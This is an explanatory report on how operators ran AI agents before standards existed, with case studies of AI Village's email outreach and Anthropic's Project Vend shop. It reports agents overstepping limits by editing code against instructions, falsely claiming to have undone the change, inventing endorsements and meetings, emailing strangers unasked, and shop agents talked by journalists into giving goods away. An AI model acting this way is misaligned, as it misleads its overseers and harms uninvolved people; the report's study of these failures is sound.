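# What Early Failures of AI Agents Teach About Running Them Before Standards Exist

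## What an AI agent is and what its operator decides

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that runs in a loop and acts through software tools. With the right tools it can send email, click through web pages, type commands on a computer or change records in a database. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets its goal, gives it tools and permissions, and is responsible for what it does. From 2025 on, nonprofits, companies, private individuals and AI laboratories ran agents in the real world before anyone had settled how to do so safely. Some agents emailed strangers or deleted databases that businesses were using. Their operators wanted to get ordinary work done or learn what agents could do, and were not attacking anyone.

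People in the field argued for years about what the word "agent" should cover. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, describes collecting 211 definitions from Twitter users, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. Willison settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (LLM stands for large language model). The goal gives the loop a stopping point. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, which the AI company Anthropic published in April 2026, emphasizes who chooses the steps. An ordinary program follows steps its author fixed in advance, while an agent works out its own steps toward the goal.

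### The agent loop

Suppose a shop tells an agent to clear its queue of customer-support tickets. The software around the model, called the harness, first puts together the prompt, a text containing the shop's instruction, its returns policy and a description of every tool the agent may use. The model processes this text and produces a request to open the oldest ticket. The harness opens the ticket, adds its contents to the text and runs the model again. The customer wants to return a tablet, so the model next requests the order record, and the harness fetches that too. The model then requests, one at a time, to issue a refund, close the ticket and open the next one. The cycle stops when the model produces a message with no tool request, such as a report that the queue is empty.

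OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle in Codex, the company's coding agent, in which a single user request can set off many rounds. Willison points out that the growing text also serves as short-term memory, because each new step starts from what the agent has already done on the task.

If the model misreads the returns policy in a chatbot, the result is a wrong sentence, which does no harm until a person acts on it. In the agent loop, the same mistake becomes a request to the refund tool, the harness carries it out, and the money is gone. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in a live laboratory setting, distinguishes agents from chat assistants by whether they perform actions or only describe them.

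Only some steps carry that danger. *τ-bench* (2024), a test by Yao and colleagues in which agents handle customer service for a simulated shop and a simulated airline, separates tools that only look things up from tools that change a record. An agent that looks up the wrong order has usually wasted only a second or two. The damage comes from tools that change records, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives examples from customer service: cancelling a booking that the customer never asked to cancel, refunding more than the customer paid, and giving account access to someone who offered only a name. An operator can sometimes restore the old record, but a refund that has already gone out or a cancelled reservation may call for compensation instead, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes.

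The agent's closing message is also separate from its work. In OpenAI's example, a coding agent finishes with a note that it has added the file the user wanted. The basic loop has no step that compares the note with the file.

### What the operator decides

Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness, the tools, and the environment it runs in. Most operators rent the model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI and have little say in how it works, but they decide most of the rest.

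The operator first sets the goal, but a goal such as "Clear the queue" does not specify whether a ticket that the agent cannot resolve should stay open, go to a colleague or get a polite refusal. The operator then chooses the agent's tools, which determine what it can do about such a ticket. In τ-bench, the agents have a tool that transfers the customer to a human. Without it, an agent could not hand a hard case to anyone.

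The operator also sets permissions and approval steps. A permission is a limit that the surrounding software enforces, such as which folders an agent may open. An approval step makes the agent wait for a person to allow an action. Teaching slides from UT Austin summarize the two as what the agent can touch and when it must ask. In Anthropic's apps, a user can allow each kind of action, require approval for it, or block it. For example, an agent might be free to read a calendar but need approval to send an invitation.

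People change these settings as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people new to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They were still supervising it, but had moved from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something looked wrong. That is a reasonable way to oversee an agent writing a draft but a poor way to oversee one issuing a refund, because the refund goes through before anyone can interrupt.

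The operator also decides what the agent keeps between sessions, since the text that builds up in the loop does not carry over by itself. According to Anthropic's manual, Claude Code starts each session by loading files of instructions that people have written and notes that the agent wrote during earlier work. OpenClaw, the open-source software for personal agents that Shapira and colleagues used, lets an agent edit its own operating instructions, so an operator who allows this no longer has sole control over them.

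Someone also has to check what the agent did. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every half hour, even when its owner is away. The detection delay, which is the time between a harmful action and the operator learning of it, can be long. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a development dataset. The agent picked an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without warning the developer. The developer found out six months later, from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

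Finally, the operator decides who can stop the agent, and how quickly. Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who has administrative control, from non-owners, who can talk to the agent but have no authority over its settings. An outsider, anyone the agent affects who never agreed to take part, may not even have a way to talk to it. For example, someone who receives an unwanted email from an agent cannot switch it off. Willison quotes a 1979 IBM training slide, "A computer can never be held accountable". That is still true, so responsibility cannot pass to the software.

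### Prompt rules and permissions

An operator can limit an agent in two ways, and many disputes about who was at fault depend on which one the operator used.

A prompt rule is a limit written into the text that the model reads, and the agent can ignore it, lose track of it or misread it. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked an agent running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service, with the instruction "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." No software blocked edits to existing files, and the agent changed a configuration file anyway. The service then failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent falsely reported that it had undone the change.

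A permission applies regardless of what the model produces. *LedgerAgent* (2026) gives an example from a simulated shop much like the one above. A customer asks to return a tablet and have $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The shop's policy allows a refund only to the original means of payment or to a gift card already on the customer's profile, and this customer had paid with a gift card. The agent offers the Mastercard refund anyway, and the customer accepts. A separate program checks each proposed change against the order record and the policy. It blocks the refund before any money moves and returns the reason to the agent, which then corrects the refund and completes the task.

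Anthropic's manual for Claude Code says that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules, while written instructions shape only what the model attempts. But the manual also warns that a rule against the command "git push", which sends code to a shared server, does not catch the same command in a slightly different form. The University of Vermont tells its staff and students that Claude Code can reach a file through its built-in file tools or through typed commands, and that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other. So the claim that an agent had no permission to do something depends on the particular software, and may be false.

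### Sandboxes, development copies and production systems

A production system is the live system that real users and data depend on. A development copy is a separate version that programmers can break without affecting anyone else. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it.

People often confuse development copies with sandboxes, but they protect different things. A development copy protects the original data, which is stored elsewhere. A sandbox protects the systems outside it, but only as long as the agent can't reach them from inside. If a sandboxed agent has the password to a live database, it can delete the database without harming the computer it runs on.

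Shapira and colleagues only partly isolated their agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that ran on a cloud company's servers. This kept the agents away from the researchers' laptops, which was important because OpenClaw on a personal machine can by default reach all the files and passwords stored there. But the agents also had email accounts, which let them send messages outside their virtual machines. Anthropic says operators should use the Claude Code mode that skips permission prompts only in isolated environments where the agent cannot cause damage. Whether an environment is that isolated depends on what the operator has connected to it.

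### Working without best practices or standards

In this report, an experimental deployment is one where an agent works on real systems or among real people before its operator knows how it will behave. Some operators deliberately ran an experiment and said so, while others gave a new product a real job without calling it an experiment.

A best practice is a way of working that experienced people have tried and broadly agree on, such as keeping a spare copy of a database, but no one has to follow it. A standard is a written specification from a recognised body, such as one for the shape of an electrical plug. It is exact enough for a stranger to check whether a product or an organisation meets it.

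Without established best practice, each operator has to answer the questions above alone, and two careful operators can disagree on whether an agent may, for example, email people it has no connection with. Outsiders cannot check these answers without a standard. Customers have no certificate to ask for, and after an accident it is hard to say whether the operator did less than it should have. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that there was no rigorous, standardised way to compare how well agents resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, or how reliably they flag their own uncertainty. Companies test their own products by their own methods, and no independent party verifies the results. Amazon has also admitted that safeguards were not yet established. The US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on agents in February 2026 that prioritises identity, authorisation and security,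 and draft standards now exist, but they are not binding.

Operators in 2025 had no rulebook for agents, but they could still follow good practices for running databases. These included backups, separate passwords for test and live systems, and a second person's review of risky changes, all of which are far older than language-model agents.

### Agents in late 2026

The models behind the failures of 2025 were much weaker than today's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In March 2025 the figure was around an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, though the margin of error on the second figure runs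 from 5 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models were still improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities were getting harder to measure.

The tasks behind these time horizons are mostly software work with answers that a computer can check. Judgement has improved more slowly. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Day-to-day work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how AI performs inside the two companies, and finds the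 extrapolated task lengths 33 and 41 times too long. These measures were not designed to be compared, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but a gap of that size is unlikely to be an artefact. Time horizons are also based on completed tasks and do not count how often an agent oversteps a limit along the way, so their rise since 2025 does not prove that the older failures have gone.

Use of agents has grown quickly among large companies but hardly at all among smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's yearly survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey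 of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In 56 percent of them, agents could already make some production changes with automated checks but no human review, or would be able to within a year. The July figure was 75 percent, and such a large change in one month is probably due partly to differences in who responded.

The most detailed data on what agents do comes from Anthropic, which in February 2026 published an analysis of about a million individual tool calls by its customers' agents. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. About 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73 percent had a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent looked irreversible. These figures are rough because a language model classified the calls and the data cover only one company's customers. The averages are reassuring, but 0.8 percent of a million calls is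 still about 8,000 actions that looked irreversible.

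## AI Village: agents that emailed strangers

Nobody can take back an email once it reaches the recipient. In AI Village, a public experiment that the nonprofit Sage has run since April 2025, agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails. Each one did little harm, but the agents' logs are public, so anyone can follow almost minute by minute how a well-meant goal led to emails that some recipients resented. Sage has since tried two remedies, and there is some evidence on how well they worked.

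### A computer, a group chat and a goal

Sage gives each agent a Linux computer with internet access, a Google Workspace account with Gmail, an account on the code-sharing site GitHub, and access to a group chat with the other agents. The models come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other leading developers. *How the AI Village works* (2026), by the project's co-creator Adam Binksmith, explains that the agents see their computers through screenshots. Every 40 actions or so, an agent writes notes on what to keep and starts its next session from them. Staff set a new goal most weeks and otherwise send perhaps one to four messages a week. In 2025, nobody at Sage reviewed the agents' emails before they went out.

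The project began with four agents whose goal was to raise as much money for charity as they could. By the end of 2025 it had involved 16 goals and 19 models, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026). The agents raised about $2,000, drew 23 people to a live event in a San Francisco park and recruited 39 participants for a study. Tekofsky, who works on the project, argues that standard tests cannot show what agents do with a computer, internet access and an open-ended goal. That is a reasonable argument for giving agents real tasks, and tasks like organizing an event are hard to do without contacting people.

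### The first warning

On 20 October 2025 Sage asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. The agents built a web tool that helps people check which benefits they can claim. According to AI Digest, the Sage website that hosts the project, the agents first tried to promote the tool on Reddit, and when that failed they started emailing charities. Two weeks later the goal changed to creating a popular daily puzzle game, and the agents wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. Tekofsky reported in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* on 21 November that four Claude models had tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

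The false statements became more exaggerated as they passed from one agent to another. Heifer International was the only charity to answer, and it turned the agents down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, apparently because someone there had replied. The other agents repeated this in their own emails. Claude Opus 4.1 had received one of the rejections and interpreted it correctly, but dozens of emails later it was telling charities that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Its notes contained both the rejection and the claim of validation. Kozobarich, an outside observer of the project, quotes a version in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* in which Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

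The puzzle emails also contained false claims, though no misread rejection had prompted them. One agent wrote that many teachers were already using the game in class, and another made up testimonials. Models from two other developers, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, sent only seven emails each. GPT-5's emails also contained invented endorsements, but Gemini's were accurate.

Tekofsky examined whether the models were lying and found no sign in the Claude agents' reasoning that they intended to. The answer matters for understanding the models, but it mattered less to the people who got the emails, because an accurate pitch would have taken up their time too. Sage did not respond by limiting whom the agents could contact. It had been more careful with people who signed up for something. During the agents' study in September, staff stepped in to keep the agents from misleading participants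 about payment and ethics board approval, a protection that journalists with public email addresses did not have.

### Christmas Day 2025

On 22 December Binksmith asked the agents, ten of them by then, to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. The message, which AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces in full, required them to "get confirmation that the act of kindness is appreciated for it to count".

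The rest of that page is a summary by a Claude model, and Sage warns that it may contain mistakes. (A similar summary of the poverty goal includes the false claim that no charity replied.) According to the summary on that page, Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 thank-you emails to software developers on the first day and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 emails. The agents kept spreadsheets of their acts. They also followed a procedure they called Law M, which was to look for Gmail's "Message sent" notice after clicking Send and then check the Sent folder.

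The programmer Simon Willison downloaded the data behind the project's replay page to find out what happened on Christmas Day, and he reproduces the log in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025). Opus 4.5 thanked Anders Hejlsberg, the designer of the programming language C#, at 10:14 Pacific time, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, at 10:28. Its third recipient was Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and UTF-8, the encoding that most web pages use for text. The log shows no reason for choosing Pike beyond his fame and achievements, and no attempt to find out whether he would like a thank-you note from a language model. Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, calls Pike an unlikely candidate for one, given his scepticism about the hype around such models.

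By 10:37 Opus 4.5 had found an email address in a change to the code of Go, using a trick it had come across on Christmas Eve. Each recorded change to a program's code normally carries its author's email address, and GitHub displays that address to anyone who adds ".patch" to the change's web address, even if the author's profile hides the email.

The agent took four sessions to send the email. In the first, it typed Pike's address into Gmail and stopped. In the second it added a subject line, and in the third it typed six paragraphs of praise. In the fourth, at 10:43, it sent the message, saw Gmail's confirmation and recorded that the Sent folder had grown from 58 emails to 59. It marked the act as complete and listed possible next recipients, including Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux.

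Law M's check of the Sent folder was a sensible way to catch emails that never went out. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page about this agent, describes a recurring failure to finish tasks, such as typing an email and never clicking Send, and the first three sessions on Pike's message fit that description. But an email in the Sent folder may not have reached anyone, because emails to invented addresses end up there too. The check also can't show whether the recipient was pleased, which was the condition Binksmith had set. GPT-5.2 put "no reply needed" in the subject line of its thanks to the Carpentries, an educational nonprofit, which made the agent less likely to learn whether the email was welcome.

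By the end of Christmas Day, the agents had counted 157 acts. The summary mentions one confirmed positive response, a warm reply from a woman with a chair-caning business. If the agents had counted only the acts that met Binksmith's condition, the total would have been close to zero for most of the week, and anyone at Sage who looked at it would have seen that the plan was failing.

Pike posted the email on Bluesky with a furious message about the money and resources that go into AI, and added, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Others complained to the agents directly. The developer Dan Abramov wrote that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed it. Van Rossum replied, "Stop." People who complained this way risked having their messages published, because the email to Pike ended with a notice that the project publishes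 all conversations with its agents by default.

### The argument over consent

Willison found it interesting to test what agents do with vague goals, but he objected that the experiment wasted uninvolved people's time and that Sage let agents email strangers without human review. He also argued that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time.

The complaint about wasted time is reasonable. Sage and its audience chose to be part of the experiment and could learn from it, but the people who received the emails never agreed to take part. The claim about human decisions is weaker as it stands, because the recipients would have been just as annoyed if someone at Sage had approved all the thank-you notes after a quick glance, and people already send each other plenty of spam without using agents. Review protects strangers only if the reviewer considers the message from the recipient's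 point of view and is willing to reject it.

A Hacker News commenter, da_grift_shift, compared the emails to a University of Minnesota project in which researchers sent flawed code to Linux maintainers to see whether they would catch it. The comparison is only partly fair, because the Minnesota researchers hid what they were doing, whereas the email to Pike named AI Village and stated that it came from an AI system. Sage was also mainly studying its agents rather than the recipients. But Binksmith's message made the recipients' appreciation the measure of success, so their reactions were part of the experiment, and nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part.

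Willison also saw comments from people who were outraged at Anthropic because the emails were signed "Claude Opus 4.5". Anthropic had no part in running the experiment. An outsider who wants an agent to stop needs to know who operates it, and they can't learn that from the model's name.

Binksmith replied to Willison on Twitter that Sage wants to know how well agents do real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, and that this requires letting them interact with the real world. This justifies giving the agents email accounts, but not letting them send emails without review. If the agents had submitted drafts for approval, Sage could still have studied whom they picked, how they found the address and what they wrote. The agents would have worked somewhat more slowly, and Sage would have seen fewer reactions from strangers. Less than four months later, Sage introduced an approval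 system of this kind.

Binksmith also expected the wasted time to be "pretty minimal". That is right for each recipient, and even several hundred short emails probably took up no more than a few hours in total. But Pike was not angry about lost time. The harm was also small partly because a thank-you note is easy to ignore. In May 2026 Willison returned to the subject in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, about an agent that manages a café for the company Andon Labs. The agent applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and it sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own orders. Willison considered this much worse than an unwanted email, and rightly so, because police officers and suppliers cannot simply delete what they receive.

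Binksmith's most convincing point was the admission that Sage should probably have told the agents to stop when they began emailing organisations during the poverty goal. Binksmith also wrote that the agents had not been emailing many people until recently. This is true in the narrow sense that few of the autumn emails reached anyone, but Sage had published the figure of 300 almost five weeks before Christmas. Most of those emails failed to reach strangers only because the agents had made up the addresses, and by Christmas Eve Opus 4.5 had a way to find real ones.

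### What Sage changed

On 26 December Sage added a rule against unsolicited emails to the agents' prompt, and Binksmith repeated it in a message to them. Willison first thought this was a poor solution, since Sage could have disabled the agents' Google accounts. But he concluded that Sage needed some kind of instruction anyway, because an agent with an unrestricted computer can register for free webmail elsewhere.

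Willison is right that disabling the accounts would not have been enough, but it would have helped. There is no sign in the log that Opus 4.5 was trying to get around a restriction; it used the Gmail account that Sage had given it. Registering for a new one is harder, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, had already held up the agents' study in September. Blocking only the easiest route can prevent many accidents, as long as the operator does not mistake it for a complete barrier. Sage could also have kept the accounts and had the mail system reject any recipient not on an approved list. The agents could then still have used Google's other services, while a prompt rule covered the routes that the mail system does not control.

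According to AI Digest's summary, the agents responded to the ban on emails by preparing contributions to other people's software projects on GitHub. A code contribution can be more work for a stranger than a thank-you note, because someone has to review it. About half an hour after the first instruction, Binksmith told the agents not to submit the contributions or post comments on GitHub either. They stopped again, then wrote a guide to doing kind things that people have asked for, built a web form where anyone could request help, and spent the afternoon waiting for Binksmith to approve it.

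### Whether the rule held in 2026

Binksmith's account gives no figures on how well the agents obeyed, so the evidence comes from individual weeks, mostly through AI-written summaries. In February Sage asked the agents to get a park cleaned. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports that the agents' formal requests for human helpers got no response, but that there were 13 volunteers, at least some of whom came through the project's articles and social media. That suggests agents can recruit people without writing to them first. However, San Francisco's parks department replied to the agents about how much notice it needed, so one of them had probably contacted it. It is unclear whether Sage had allowed this.

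In March the agents' goal was to interact with AI agents outside the project. Within half an hour, according to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026), they had opened more than 20 issues on other agent projects. An issue is a public message on a software project's page, and the project's maintainers usually read it. Some of the issues the agents said they had opened turned out not to exist, so the true number may be lower. Although the goal was contact with machines, the agents pursued it partly through channels that people use, which Binksmith had closed to them in December. It is unclear whether Sage meant that ban to last beyond that week.

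In the same week, the agents tried to send a comment on AI identity to the standards agency NIST, but email quarantines and website errors blocked them. An agent from outside the project then helped submit it. This is a variation on Willison's point about the open browser. Comments on public policy are hardly spam, but an operator who has closed every route on an agent's own computer may still have to consider what other agents will send on its behalf.

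In mid-April, Sage introduced a second remedy, a tool that agents use to request approval for unsolicited outreach. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* reports that a bug lost all the requests on the first day and that approvals were slow afterwards. By June, Binksmith writes, agents had to use the tool before contacting real people or posting on websites meant for humans. Agents specify the recipient and the content, and Sage approves the request only if the message should provide substantial value to the recipient. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote to them first or to contact other AIs.

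This is a much better check than Law M because a person now considers whether the recipient is likely to want the message. But it still depends on the agents following prompts. Sage tells them to use the tool, and if the tool refuses a request, the agent gets a prompt not to go ahead. Binksmith describes nothing in the software that would stop an agent from opening Gmail and sending the message anyway, so an agent that forgets the instruction can skip the approval step.

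The restrictions may have hurt the agents' fundraising. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) compares the $510 raised by that spring's charity fundraiser with the roughly $2,000 that weaker models had raised a year earlier. Kozobarich notes that the rules against cold contact made outreach harder. Tekofsky mostly blames a loss of human interest, since viewers could no longer join the agents' chat and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. So much changed between the two fundraisers that nobody can tell how much the rules affected the total.

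The rules also did little to curb the agents' tendency to produce messages in bulk. Most of the fundraiser's promotion went to other AIs, which the rules exempted. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Those comments are far better there than in people's inboxes, but agents could again send bulk messages to people through any channel the rules don't cover. AI Digest's page on Opus 4.5 describes a later campaign for newsletter subscribers on Substack in which the agent gave thousands of likes, each of which normally sends the writer a notification. During the same campaign, the agent published a reader's name without asking, which a rule about first contact does not address.

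### What Sage says it learned

Tekofsky's review of 2025 lists the thank-you emails among several events that led Sage to change the agents' instructions or surroundings. Tekofsky concludes that all of these events "could have been foreseen", but that a failure's severity and form are hard to predict. Pike's fury supports the point about severity. The emails themselves were easy to anticipate, since the agents had been emailing strangers since October. Tekofsky also warns against generalising, because Sage runs a single copy of each model, with its own accumulated notes, and another copy might behave differently. The events show that agents can do such things, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

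According to Binksmith, Sage introduced the approval tool after observing that agents often overestimated how much people would value their messages, or did not consider this at all. Telling agents to contact people only when it helps them would therefore not be enough, because it relies on judgement the agents lack. Sage has since released more than a year of the agents' transcripts to researchers, who could use them to count how often an agent contacted someone without asking for approval.

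## Project Vend: an agent that ran a shop

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let an agent run a small shop inside its San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The customers were Anthropic's own employees, so the experiment was more contained than Sage's, whose agents wrote to people who had never heard of them. The shop had a balance, so the effects of bad decisions could be measured in dollars. Anthropic also changed the agent's set-up and continued the experiment, which gives some evidence on whether better models or better procedures do more to prevent mistakes.

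Andon Labs, the AI evaluation company that later opened the Stockholm café, built the shop and kept it stocked. It had already developed *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulated vending business that tests how long a model can stay on one task. Some runs failed. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not get its items into the machine, sent a "FINAL NOTICE" that the business had closed, and later emailed an emergency complaint about fees it still had to pay.

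### The set-up

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad where customers checked themselves out. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to the part of its instructions reproduced in Anthropic's June 2025 report *Project Vend*, Claudius owned a vending machine, was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance dropped below zero. It started with $1,000.

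Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout, keep notes, and talk to customers on Slack, an office chat service. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was longer than the text a model can process at once. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop for an hourly fee and also played the wholesaler, without telling the agent. Claudius's email tool could not send real email, so the agent could not email strangers and cause the kind of harm that AI Village caused later the same year.

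### Phase one: a month of losses

The first phase ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. In that time the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800.

Claudius did parts of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when someone asked for Chocomel, a chocolate milk, and it set up a pre-order service after an employee suggested one. It also refused orders for sensitive items when employees tried to get it to misbehave.

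Its pricing was much worse. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Taking the offer would have earned about $85 before shipping, roughly two-fifths of what the shop lost that month. Claudius raised a price because of high demand only once, on a citrus fruit, from $2.50 to $2.95. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge that had it for free, even after a customer pointed this out.

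Employees also talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and other customers then used those codes to argue their own prices down. One employee asked why it offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99 percent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would eliminate the codes, but within days it was offering them again. Nothing in the checkout software enforced the plan, so the promise constrained Claudius no more than a rule in its prompt would have.

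For a while, Claudius also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. Anthropic reports no lost payments, but both customers and the shop could have lost money.

### One loss-making sale

The shop's biggest single drop in value came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and then priced them below what it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking the cost. Anthropic doesn't give the cubes' prices, so the figures here are invented, except for the 25 percent discount and the $3.00 can.

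Suppose a cube costs the shop $80, including delivery, and Claudius quotes $60 because that sounds reasonable. The staff discount takes off another $15, so the customer pays $45 and the shop loses $35. If a can of Coke Zero costs the shop $1 and sells for $3, the shop has to sell 18 cans to recover that money. Six cube sales like this would lose $210, about as much as the shop lost in the whole month.

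The quote did more damage than the discount. If Claudius had looked up the cost and set a price with a 50 percent margin, it would have asked for $160. The same discount would have lowered that to $120, and the shop would still have made $40. An agent that is too generous can stay in business if it starts from the right price, so Anthropic's later changes focused on what Claudius had to look up before giving a quote.

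### The days around 1 April

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee objected, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

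The episode ended when Claudius wrote in its notes that security had met with it and explained everything as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting had taken place. Anthropic does not know what set the episode off or why it stopped, but it says parts of the set-up were misleading, since Claudius was told it was using email when it was using Slack. The damage was slight, but the notes Claudius relied on as memory now contained a false record. In the same way, an agent at AI Village kept a charity's supposed approval in its notes.

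### Phase two: new models, records and a CEO

Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend* (2025), came out in December. Anthropic had moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5, and had rewritten its instructions. Claudius now had a customer database for tracking orders, suppliers and deliveries, and an inventory that always showed what the shop had paid for each item. It could create payment links to collect money before ordering anything. It could compare prices in a full web browser but still couldn't pay, so a person had to check every purchase.

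Anthropic also introduced procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before quoting either. It then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but both were more realistic. Anthropic set these procedures through the prompt. It writes of "forcing" Claudius to follow them, but describes no software that would have blocked an unresearched quote.

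Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, to set sales targets and approve financial decisions. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. But Seymour Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A 25 percent discount on a $20 item costs the shop $5, while a refund costs $20, so nobody can tell whether the shop gained without the underlying counts. Seymour Cash also made a subtraction error. One of its messages gives a revenue target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, but the gap was actually $12,350.80. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

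A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. The business also added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

Anthropic's charts of combined weekly profit across all sites show that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the later part of phase two. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs, reports the company's similar conclusion that by the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit. Anthropic does not say whether its figures include the cost of running the models, which could turn a profit into a loss in a business this small.

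### What still went wrong

An engineer asked Claudius to fix a price now for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash supported the idea and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference in price. If onions had risen to $0.80, the shop would have owed the engineer $60. This is a futures contract, and the United States has banned futures contracts on onions since 1958. The agents dropped the plan only because another employee knew the law. The new procedures would not have caught the problem, because they covered prices and delivery times and no one had thought to include a legal check.

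When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to employ anyone, and the pay was well below California's minimum wage. In a vote on what to call the new chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence to speak for a whole department. Claudius accepted the claim and then announced that a staff member named Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. Anthropic's staff had to reinstate Seymour Cash as chief executive.

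Claudius faced its hardest test outside Anthropic. In November 2025 the company let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom use the phase-one version and then the phase-two version. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine there, describes the three weeks in an article that To Vima republished. The first version was strict while only a few people could talk to it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One persuaded it over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it then declared a day of free goods. Another cited a made-up company rule, and it set all prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine and gave them away, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

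Futurism reports that people at first approved Claudius's orders and later let it spend up to $80 without asking. A PlayStation 5 costs several times the limit, so if the limit applied at the time, a person probably approved the purchase. Requiring approval does little to protect a budget when the people involved are enjoying the chaos.

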